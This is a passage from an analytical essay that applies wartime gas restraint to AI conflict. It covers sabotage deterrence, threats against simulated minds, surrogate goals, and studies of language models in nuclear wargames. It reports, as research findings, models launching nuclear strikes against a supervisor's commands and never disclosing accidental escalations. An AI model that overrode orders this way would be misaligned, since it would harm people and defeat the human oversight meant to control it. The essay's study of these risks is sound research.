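The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, which would let one state get its way indefinitely in every area of power. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) are far from sure that AI could provide one. The leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could accept. But like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, they think a mistaken belief in such an advantage could be enough to start a preventive war.

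They also explain why doubt could keep the peace. A rival of the United States might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the Americans are about to get it, or that they would use it to destroy other states. If the rival gives each of these a 50 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, it faces a 12.5 per cent risk of being destroyed. In the example above, if the two sides would otherwise share the disputed thing equally, the weaker state should wait as long as the risk is below about 23 per cent. If the rival becomes certain of the first two points, the risk rises to 50 per cent and it attacks. Reassurance about American intentions could then prevent the attack by bringing the risk back below about 23 per cent, without having to eliminate it.

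The threshold depends heavily on how destructive the war would be. If the war would destroy four-fifths of what the two sides are fighting over, as a nuclear war might, the weaker state should wait unless it puts the risk above about 86 per cent. This is a good reason to expect nuclear powers to tolerate a lot of uncertainty about each other's AI.

Patell and Guest examine several ways in which the United States could promise restraint.

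| Measure | How it might work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | The government makes a public promise and would lose its reputation by breaking it | A dominant state might not care about its reputation |
| Sunk costs | The government spends something it cannot recover | An aggressive government would pay as well |
| Reducible costs | The government deposits assets and recovers them if it keeps its promise | The assets may be worth less than domination |
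| Foreclosure guarantees | Developers build AI systems that cannot or will not help to destroy other states | Rivals would find this hard to verify |

Sunk costs can help make a threat believable, but they do little for a promise not to use AI to dominate others. Suppose a restrained government values being left alone to develop its AI at 20, while an aggressive one values it at 100 because it plans to dominate everyone afterwards. The aggressive government would be willing to spend at least as much as the restrained one to avoid an attack, so the spending wouldn't show which was which. A deposit that a government loses if it breaks the promise could separate them. If the aggressive government would get 100 by dominating and 20 by holding back, the threat of losing a deposit worth more than 80 would make it hold back, provided it couldn't seize the deposit once it was dominant.

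Most of these measures are also weakened because a promise that binds a government today may mean little once AI has made it far more powerful, and because the people in charge may change or want different things. Patell and Guest therefore favour combining measures, including regular diplomacy, rules inside government, and respect for other countries' sovereignty in the documents that set out how AI systems should behave. An AI system that reliably refused to help destroy another state would play something like the part Speer claimed for himself. But nobody yet knows how to guarantee such refusals, and a rival would also have to be sure that no secret data centre was running a system without them.

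### Threatening to sabotage the project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes relying on threats instead of trust. Hendrycks and his colleagues expect that if one state tries to gain control over the others through AI, its rivals will disable the project before it succeeds. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading powers.

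The attacks would escalate in steps. A rival might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes would come later, and threats against targets unrelated to AI would come last. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree beforehand on what these steps mean, place large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections, so that a rival does not attack a centre that only serves customers.

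Under the wartime restraint, Britain and Germany could each own gas as long as they did not use it, but under the sabotage scheme a state is attacked for building something, before it has harmed anyone. The line between permitted and forbidden work therefore falls within research, where a better algorithm may take a project across it without any new construction.

Secret sabotage is also a poor warning. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are hard to predict even without faults, which helps to conceal an attack. But a developer that puts the damage down to bad luck will not be deterred, and one that mistakes an ordinary failure for sabotage may retaliate against an innocent rival.

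Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think carefully designed deterrence might be a better choice than racing, but they warn that the scheme could become unstable if developers learn to block sabotage. The threat would then depend on missiles, and a state might doubt that its rival would risk a war between nuclear powers over a training run. Patell and Guest object to some supporters' assumption that states can never trust each other with such powerful AI. They think states could act to create that trust.

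### Chips, power stations and factories

The case for deterrence is stronger if AI still depends on things that rivals can see. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to spot a giant government AI project easily. Putting a large data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and the annual spending behind it at hundreds of billions of dollars.

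Better algorithms do not remove this dependence, because researchers need computers to find out which of their ideas work. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by research computing power to the power of 0.45. In this model, a developer whose computing power stays the same must multiply its research labour by about 3.5 to double its pace. Many improvements also work best in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times as large 4 times as efficient, so a small secret project would gain little from learning it.

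One training run may be small enough to hide. If an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 25,000 of them could complete 10²⁶ operations in about four months. That many chips is one in 800 of the world's total. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for treaties that depend on monitoring computing power. Another user replied that this depends on how much computing power the dangerous abilities require, and that Anthropic's strongest models had probably used more than 10²⁶ operations.

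A visible data centre also reveals less than a gas factory did, because the same chips can switch within hours from answering customers' questions to searching for weaknesses in a rival's networks. It is a weak signal of resolve too, because a firm that expects its data centre to make a profit has not given up money to back a threat.

Inspectors could look at how developers use their chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how developers divide their computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a system of records and audits for checking such figures. They think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if developers tried to cheat. A developer with the equivalent of a million H100s could then still hide the use of 60,000, more than twice as many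 as the run above would need.

Physical weapons are harder to produce in secret because they still have to be manufactured. The German chemist Gerhard Schrader recognized the military potential of tabun in December 1936, but the Silesian factory was not fully working until early 1942. An AI system might have shortened the search for the chemical from years to days, but Germany would still have needed the factory, raw materials and shells. An attack on a power grid through its own computers has no such delay, because it does damage with machinery the victim has already built.

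## What if the victims of reprisal are simulated minds?

An attack on a power grid requires no arms industry, but the rival must have a grid. A threat to mistreat simulated minds would require only the threatener's own computers. If a mind can run as software and can suffer, an AI agent could threaten to create such minds and mistreat them unless a rival gave way. Strategists call a threat against what a rival cares about, such as its population, a countervalue threat. Churchill's threat to German cities was an example. A threat to simulated minds would also be a countervalue threat, but it would depend on the rival's compassion for strangers.

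The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed such harms in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* under the name "mind crime". His main example is an AI that harms simulated people as a side effect of predicting human behaviour. It might simulate people in so much detail that the simulations were conscious, put them through unpleasant situations and then delete them. Bostrom also mentioned that an AI might threaten to mistreat simulated minds as blackmail. The term has since broadened, and Nathan Rourke's 2025 book *Mind Crime* uses it for the abuse, exploitation and suffering of digital minds in general, according to Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education programme at the University of Texas.

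Researchers who study "s-risks", the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, have paid most attention to blackmail. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, counts threats as an important source of these risks, whether an agent makes them to extort something or as a conflict escalates.

### Hostages that the threatener creates

Britain and Germany threatened to use gas on people who already existed and lived on the other side. An attacker needed bombers and airfields within range to reach them, and a defender could try to shoot the bombers down. A threatener would control simulated hostages from the start, so a rival's vulnerability would depend on what it cared about, and its distance and defences would not help.

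City populations were also fixed in size. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that anyone with the hardware can copy software exactly and quickly, so a population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. The main limit is computing power.

A gas attack on a city would have been obvious within hours, whereas a data centre that was mistreating simulated minds might look from the outside just like one that was answering customers' questions. This makes the harm hard to trace, but it also weakens the threat, because a rival that refused to give way could not tell whether the threatener had carried it out or only claimed to. Even if the rival gave in, it could not be sure that the harm had stopped.

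Civilians could make gas less effective by putting on masks, going to shelters or leaving the city. Simulated minds could not protect themselves, because whoever runs the computer controls everything they experience. Only outsiders could protect them, for example by inspecting data centres.

Finally, nobody doubted that the people of London or Hamburg could suffer, but philosophers disagree about whether software can. *Sims and Vulnerability* quotes a common argument that it might. Consciousness seems to be a product of the brain, brain cells obey the laws of physics, and a computer can in principle calculate what physical systems do to any level of precision, so we should take seriously the possibility that a simulated brain would be conscious. The philosopher John Searle objected to such reasoning by pointing out that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Similarly, simulating a brain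 may not be enough to produce feelings.

Doubt about whether simulated minds can suffer weakens a threat against them but doesn't remove it. An agent that weighs harms by their probability, and sees a 10 per cent chance that a million simulated minds can suffer, will treat a threat to them like a threat to 100,000 people. *The Interests of Digital Minds* argues for caution with a story about two pest exterminators who hear what may be knocking inside a sealed building and start pumping in the gas anyway. It concludes that we should take precautions, especially easy and inexpensive ones. But surrendering something valuable to anyone who claims to hold digital hostages is neither easy nor inexpensive, and it would encourage more such claims.

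### How many minds could a computer hold?

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain. His main estimates ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, and he put the chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed at less than 10 per cent.

The table shows these figures as rough costs. The calculations use the earlier figure of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for an H100 chip, a world total equivalent to 20 million H100s, and an assumed rent of $2 an hour per H100. Actual rents vary, but by far less than the estimates of the computing power needed.

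| Operations a second for one mind | H100s needed | Rent for a year | Minds that all the world's AI chips could run at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.025 | $440 | 800 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 2.5 | $44,000 | 8 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 250 | $4.4 million | 80,000 |
| 10²¹ | 2.5 million | $44 billion | 8 |

On the middle estimate, all the AI chips in the world could run fewer simulated minds than there were Germans without a gas mask in 1945 (25 million). Cheaper and more plentiful chips would raise the number of minds.

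Carlsmith estimated how much computing power it would take to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, using software that nobody has yet written. He did not estimate how much it would take to produce experience. Simulating every brain cell might take far more than his estimate, and a simpler mind that could still suffer might take far less, so the range in the table is probably too narrow.

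### When only one side cares

Gas could hurt both sides in much the same way, so each could retaliate in kind. Suppose instead that agent A cares about simulated suffering and agent B does not. B can pressure A by threatening simulated minds, but the same threat from A would not deter B, because B loses nothing if A carries it out. A would also have caused more of the suffering it wanted to prevent.

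In the earlier model, a reply deters an attacker by ending its gain and imposing a loss, L. Here B's gain continues and L is zero for B, so no reply in kind can deter B, however fast or certain it is.

Threats to harm simulated minds are dangerous when one agent cares about those minds and the other does not. If neither cared, such threats would have no force. If both cared, they could threaten each other, but each would also hate to carry out its own threat, so they would have even more reason for restraint than Britain and Germany had.

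Ethiopia and China also couldn't retaliate in kind when Italy and Japan used gas against them, because they lacked gas and aircraft. An ally could in principle have supplied both, but an agent that cares about simulated minds can't fix its inability to retaliate by acquiring more computers. The last months of Nazi Germany are a closer parallel, because the threat to German cities had lost much of its deterrent effect by then.

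The asymmetry also puts a compassionate agent at a disadvantage in bargaining. A developer that feared such threats might build an agent that did not care about simulated minds, or pretended not to. If enough developers did this, the threats would have no targets, but any concern for the minds would also disappear.

Complete indifference may be rare while AI agents still answer to people, because a government whose agent made such threats might face outraged voters and allies even if the agent felt nothing. An agent acting for itself would be harder to restrain.

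### Refusal and other penalties

A caring agent can remove the motive for a threat by refusing to give in. Suppose a threatener gains 10 if its target yields and spends 1 on carrying out the threat if the target refuses. Let y be the chance that the target yields. The threat pays only if:

10y > 1 × (1 − y)

The threat is therefore worthwhile if the target yields more than one time in 11. If the threatener loses 5 by carrying it out, the target must yield more than a third of the time. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, notes that threateners bear a direct loss when they cause harm and sometimes also risk retaliation or legal action. If these risks add an expected loss of 10 to the original 1, the target must yield more than about half the time.

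Rivals could punish an agent for mistreating simulated minds without mistreating any in return. Even an agent that cares nothing for such minds needs chips, electricity and access to networks, and its rivals could take these away. But it is harder to agree in advance how many data centres would be a fair penalty for mistreating a thousand minds than it was to promise gas for gas. Destroying the data centres would also destroy any minds running in them.

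Rivals may never see the harm, but they can punish the threat, because a threat has no effect until its target receives it. In the example above, an expected penalty of 10 for making a threat would leave the threatener with no profit even if the target always gave in. The target would still have to find out who sent the threat.

As with hard demands, refusal does not stop a threatener that has already committed itself. Baumann adds that threateners have a reason to punish an agent that adopts a policy of refusal, to discourage others from doing the same. That punishment would harm whatever the agent really cared about.

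### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal is a harmless goal deliberately added to draw threats away from what an agent really values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 while working at the center, which researches s-risks. Baumann published it the following year, and Yudkowsky reached a similar idea independently.

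In Baumann's example, Alice fears that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She changes her goals so that she also strongly wants to prevent a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across from existing. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere, and Alice may still pay to stop him. But if she refuses and Bob carries out this threat, he makes the sphere and she survives.

Clifton suggests an AI with a surrogate goal, so that it treats a threat to simulate clouds as seriously as a threat against what its overseers value. For an agent that cares about simulated minds, the two threats would be closely matched, since a rival could spend the same computing power on clouds as on minds. Suppose a rival makes 100 threats, each against a thousand minds, and the agent refuses ten of them. If the rival carries out those ten, 10,000 minds suffer. If the rival threatens to simulate clouds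 instead, the agent still gives in 90 times, but the ten threats carried out produce only simulated clouds.

This approach suits the asymmetry because it doesn't require the threatener to have compassion. B only has to find the harmless threat at least as useful as the harmful one. The approach also leaves B no worse off, so B has no reason to punish A for adopting the goal. However, A loses as much to extortion as before, and B may grow stronger from what it gains.

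### Improvements that are safe for both sides

Surrogate goals are one of the kinds of agreement, mentioned earlier, that leave every side at least as well off whatever its original strategy was. Researchers call such agreements safe Pareto improvements.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with large oil reserves.

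1. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission. The commission can demand the desert or give it up, and can raise an army or not.
2. A country with an army can invade one without, so each commission does better with an army whatever the other does. Both will raise one, and if both also demand the desert, they will fight a devastating war.
3. The parliaments could instead forbid armies and tell both commissions to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as that war.
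4. Each commission then faces a choice with the same structure as before, so it should demand or give way exactly as it would have done.
5. In every case where there would have been a war, there is now only a harmless dispute between two leaders.

Neither parliament has to predict what the commissions will decide or agree on who deserves the desert. But each instruction must apply only if the other country has given the matching one. Otherwise, an army could march against an unarmed neighbour. The argument also assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

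It might be hard to verify that an AI commission really dreaded a harmless dispute. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that others can check afterwards. The players first promise what they will really do after each possible result of a symbolic game. They then play that game, for example by writing their choices on paper.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), by the same two researchers, adds payments. Take a game of chicken in which each driver gets 3 if both swerve and loses 9 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. Each driver writes down "dare" or "swerve" instead of choosing on the road. If both write "dare", they both swerve and earn 6 between them, but pay 24 to an outsider, so each still loses 9. They sell the right to receive this payment beforehand.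 If each driver dares one time in six, they owe the payment one time in 36, so the right is worth about 0.67. The drivers fear a clash as much as before, but they split the money from the sale and nobody crashes.

Payments made such agreements much more common in tests on 50,000 random games of each size, from three to nine options per player. The payments also gave the players more to argue about, because a game often has several safe improvements and each player may prefer a different one.

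*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) partly solves this problem with programs that renegotiate. Suppose two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second slot reverses this, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot, there is no meeting and both principals get nothing. A renegotiating program makes the same demand, but offers to accept the third slot if the demands clash.

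The offer is safe because it gives the rival no more than the rival would have got by giving way completely, so the rival has no new reason to be stubborn. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, agents have no reason to refuse a fallback that gives each side at least as much as it would get from the efficient deal it likes least.

The fallback can also be a less destructive conflict. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, one AI demands half the influence over a successor's values. The other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They could agree to fight for control without the device if their demands clash. Two agents could likewise agree to leave simulated hostages out of a conflict. Britain and Germany did something similar when they fought without gas while keeping their war aims.

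Rivals could also fall back on the simulated war mentioned earlier. In an example from Clifton's 2020 agenda, a country has a 60 per cent chance of winning a territory worth 10, but would suffer war damage worth 3 whether it won or lost. It expects to gain 3 from fighting and 6 from a lottery with the same odds. However, a simulation detailed enough to contain conscious soldiers and civilians would be a mind crime of Bostrom's original kind. Rivals need the simulation only to set the lottery's odds, so they should use the crudest one that both will trust.

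### When the methods fail

A surrogate goal fails if the threatener doesn't believe in it. We learn what others value largely by watching what they do, but a good surrogate goal should hardly affect what an agent does when nobody is threatening it. Baumann writes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that an agent may have to waste resources on its surrogate goal to convince others that it is real. Once the agent has adopted the goal, it also has a reason to keep it secret, because anyone who learns of it can make new threats. Agents that could read each other's goals directly would avoid much of this difficulty, but this is not yet possible with neural networks.

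The two threats must also be about equally attractive to the threatener. Suppose the agent thinks its rival would lose 10 units by carrying out either threat, but the rival knows it would lose only 8 by carrying out the harmful one. The rival will then choose the harmful threat. The agent could make the harmless threat more attractive by giving in to it more readily, but it would then lose more to extortion and might attract more threats.

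Concern for simulated suffering is likely to be shared, unlike Alice's wish to stay alive, and shared concerns are harder to protect. If ten agents care about simulated minds and only one adopts a surrogate goal, a rival that wants to pressure all ten will still threaten the minds. If the ten choose different surrogate goals, a single threat against the minds remains the easiest way to pressure them all. They would have to coordinate on a common surrogate goal, and each might prefer one that attracted fewer threats to itself.

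The order of adding the surrogate goal and setting the agent's demands also matters. An agent that already has the surrogate goal has a reason to avoid provoking threats against that goal. If people set the agent's demands first and add the surrogate goal later, they may demand too much, because they know the threats will not hurt them.

The Center on Long-Term Risk also worries that a sensible safety rule could block the method. If developers forbade an AI to change its goals without human approval, it could not adopt a surrogate goal after a war had killed everyone able to approve it. The center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when nobody can be consulted. That exception would be risky because it relies on the AI to judge correctly, and report honestly, that no human can be reached.

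In their account of renegotiation, DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that agents can read each other's programs exactly and are certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The center adds that one of their published programs may offer its fallback too readily, leaving a rival with little to lose by bargaining harder.

### Tests on language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. For example, a rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless a business stops an advertising campaign. In the harmless version, the rival threatens to burn $100 of its own money instead. The researchers had GPT-4 generate such pairs, then filtered and corrected them by hand, leaving 101. They measured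 whether a model gave in to the money-burning threats as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary ones.

Simply explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked poorly, but a three-step method did much better. In separate requests, the model checked whether the message contained a threat to burn money, rewrote that threat as an ordinary one, and responded to the rewritten threat. The third request mentioned neither surrogate goals nor burning money. Training a model directly on examples worked about as well as the three-step method.

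The methods differed more in their side effects. An agent with this goal should not start opposing the burning of money when no one is threatening it, as when artists burn banknotes. In 1,216 situations that involved burning money but no threat to do so, the three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 per cent. Training changed them by about 9 per cent, and the prompt alone, without written reasoning, changed them by more than 10 per cent.

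The models were old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and newer models would probably follow the instructions better. But the test was easier than a real conflict, because the models could only give in or refuse, and every harmful threat had an obvious harmless equivalent. In early trials, some models refused every threat, which would make a surrogate goal trivial to add, while others gave in even to pointless threats. The researchers wrote instructions to prevent both.

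The experiment also had no live opponent that could choose which of the two kinds of threat to make, so it tested whether a model can treat a harmless threat as a serious one, but not whether a rival would believe that the model does so and leave the original target alone.

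## Would AI systems share anything like the aversion to gas?

Penalties and surrogate goals change what an agent expects to gain or lose from a threat. The restraint on gas also depended on people who disliked the weapon or had never come to want it, and on a limit that both sides could recognize. AI agents would need some equivalent of these if they had little fear of reprisal, like the United States in 1945.

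### "No gas" and "some gas"

Schelling asked what other rule about gas the belligerents could have reached without negotiating. They might have allowed gas only against soldiers, only for defenders or only after a warning. But unlike "no gas", "some gas" leaves open how much, where and in what circumstances. Each side could only have guessed which limit the other had in mind, and one wrong guess might have ended the chance of any limit at all.

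Suppose two sides each choose one of ten possible limits without consulting each other. If both choose at random, they agree one time in ten. If one limit is so obvious that each side has an 80 per cent chance of choosing it, they agree on it 64 per cent of the time. Schelling proposed a similar test for nuclear weapons, in which people separately write down a limit and win a prize only if they all write the same one. He predicted that few people would match anyone who wrote something other than a simple, all-or-nothing limit.

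Few harms between AI systems have such a simple limit.

| Harm | A possible all-or-nothing rule | Where it blurs |
|---|---|---|
| Launching nuclear weapons | No AI system may order a launch | An AI system may still advise the person who does |
| Blacking out a city | No attacks on power grids | Spying on a grid looks like preparing to attack it |
| Breaking into computers | No unauthorised access | States already spy on each other this way |
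| Spoiling a rival's training run | No interference | Training runs also fail by themselves |
| Mistreating simulated minds | No simulated minds | Nobody agrees on which programs are minds |

The clearest limits are those on sudden, visible events such as a launch or a blackout. A cap on computing power is harder to agree on without talks, because 10²⁶ operations is one of many possible numbers. Schelling made the same point about the Korean War. The difference between atomic and other weapons gave both sides an obvious limit, but a maximum size for atomic weapons would not have.

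He also thought a country could not use nuclear weapons in one war and expect the rule against using them to hold in the next. If he was right, it is already too late for a rule against all unauthorised access to computers. Rivals would need a rule against something more serious, perhaps physical damage.

One side can sometimes set the line on its own. In Schelling's example, two parachutists land apart and need to find each other. If one had idly mentioned on the plane that he would head for the highest hill, both would go there, even if the other disliked climbing. A later passage by Schelling, quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, describes the Geneva Protocol in a similar way. The treaty provided an agreement that both sides could keep if they chose to, though it was not itself the reason nobody used gas.

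### Rules, refusals and orders

AI developers already publish rules that could help to draw such lines. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and grouped the guidance under five values, including minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries that OpenAI sets and that developers and users must work within. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also contains a few absolute prohibitions, including bans on helping anyone to attack power grids or to make chemical weapons capable of mass casualties.

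An absolute prohibition is the closest match to "no gas", because a rival can understand it without knowing how the model weighs other considerations. Most of the guidance is less definite. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. That may produce better decisions, but a rival can't easily predict them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what a model should do in difficult cases. A crisis between armed rivals would be one of those cases.

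Published rules describe how a developer wants its models to behave, but the models may behave differently. A military could also train its own agents to follow different rules that it keeps secret.

A strong aversion could weaken deterrence. Roosevelt detested gas but promised to retaliate with it. A model that had learned never to attack a power grid would presumably refuse to do so even in retaliation, and a rival that had read the model's rules would expect this. The developer could make an exception for reprisals, but then anyone who wanted the model to strike first would only have to convince it that the rival had already attacked.

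Human approval would be the closest equivalent to the control wartime leaders kept over gas. OpenAI's revised Model Spec adds a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) reports. In an earlier explanation of the document, OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity was its own goal, and that it wanted its models to follow a chain of command rather than pursue that goal autonomously.

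An obedient agent would not do the equivalent of a field commander releasing gas without permission. But it would also lack the reluctance of an army that had no use for gas. If its principal ordered first use, only the developer's fixed limits could stop it. An agent that refused such orders would have that reluctance, but its principal would have less control over it. Developers have to choose how to balance obedience against reluctance, and a rival would have to guess what they chose.

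*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. It adds that language models may still shape the assessments and options that reach those humans. The need for Roosevelt's approval was an obstacle to using gas partly because his planners expected him to refuse. A leader who sees only the options an AI system has selected may be a much weaker obstacle.

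AI developers are also more familiar with hacking than the armies were with gas. They routinely test new models by asking them to break into computers, which takes skills close to those of ordinary programming. In this respect AI agents are more like the German submariners who had trained to attack merchant shipping than the generals who had neglected gas.

### Training that rewards beating others

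Training could also produce the opposite of an aversion. Clifton's worry about spite applies when developers keep the agents that do best relative to their opponents. Biologists have studied how evolution could favour spite in this way.

Suppose two agents would each score 10, but one can give up 1 point to take 3 from the other, and so win 9 to 7. A developer that keeps only the winner has selected the spiteful agent, although both did worse than they could have. In a contest among a hundred agents, the same move would put the spiteful agent ahead of its victim but behind the other 98. Training is therefore most likely to select for spite when it pits agents against each other in pairs, or when an agent can harm most of its competitors at once.

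Clifton describes a second route, in which an AI system learns from human preferences and copies biases that make people quicker to fight than they would approve of on reflection. He suggests finding and removing the training environments that reward such traits. He argues by analogy with evolution and offers no experiment showing that current training methods produce spiteful agents. But a developer could accidentally create the conditions he describes, for example by training agents on wargames in which one side's gain is always the other's loss.

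### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a wargame of this kind, but only to test models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

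On every turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident would replace it with something more extreme. Only the player who suffered the accident learned that it was an accident.

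At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack, such as a strike on cities, in 76 per cent. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

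The models did treat some level of escalation as a limit, but a much higher one than human leaders have observed since 1945. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents escalated its slightly less extreme choices. Payne found that Claude and Gemini discussed nuclear weapons mostly as tools, while GPT-5.2 tried to limit its strikes to military targets.

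Threats seldom made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included mere signals. For actual nuclear use, Payne gives 18 per cent in his main text and 14 per cent, or 4 cases in 28, in an appendix. The players also made 285 explicit conditional threats, and opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27 per cent of them. These figures probably understate deterrence, because Payne counts it as a failure when an opponent stayed at the same level. A threat to answer an attack on the homeland has worked if that attack never comes, even if fighting continues elsewhere.

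No player ever chose any of the eight concessions on offer, however small. Accidental escalations happened in 18 of the 21 games, and opponents treated them as deliberate. Payne had prompted players to consider telling their opponents when an escalation was an accident, but none ever did. At Anzio, by contrast, an honest message from the Allied commander had been enough to keep the Germans from treating an accident as deliberate.

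Payne also argues that credibility can speed up a conflict. When Claude played itself, both sides had reputations for doing what they said. He reports nuclear use by the fourth turn and a decisive victory on the seventh, and suggests that each side escalated instead of holding back because it believed the other's threats. But one player's reasoning on the fifth turn describes both sides as having gone only as far as nuclear signalling, so actual use may have started slightly later.

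The other games between copies give this explanation little support. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, but they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Gemini, which did not trust each other, reached the nuclear level on the first turn. Payne ran only one such game per model, and the crises differed. Claude's game set a rising power against a declining one, while GPT-5.2's tested an alliance. The different outcomes could come from the models, the crises or chance.

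GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between games with and without a deadline. Without one, it used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games and lost all four it played against other models. With one, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. Payne thinks its safety training had created a high threshold for escalation rather than a ban. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, and in one of them Payne told players that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation.

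The rules also favoured escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Threats against cities counted for much less until someone had used a tactical nuclear weapon. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but the score did not include civilian deaths. In terms of the earlier model, Payne set a high g and left out most of L. A human player who wanted to win might have used nuclear weapons too. Developers have since replaced all three AI models.

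### Other wargames and a test without reprisals

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put earlier language models in charge of invented nations, and most escalated. Some built up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 later models with similar results. Some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not remove the problem. If real agents behaved like this, requiring a principal's approval would be a weak safeguard.

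Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use. They gave eight newer models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation, and asked each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended actual use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation more often than any other model.

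Part of the gap between 1.9 and 95 per cent comes from the number of decisions in each game. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice had an independent 1.9 per cent chance of being nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games would include nuclear use. Payne's scoring and deadlines may account for much of the rest.

The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, even though only the order of the options changed. Seven of the eight models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons most often when advising North Korea. A rival could not treat such a disposition as a taboo, because it could not know which answer the model would give.

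A taboo should matter most when there is no fear of reprisal. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested this with nine models. Each advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with a country that had no nuclear weapons. Launching guaranteed victory and carried no risk. In one version, the nuclear-armed country was already certain to win, so launching would gain it nothing.

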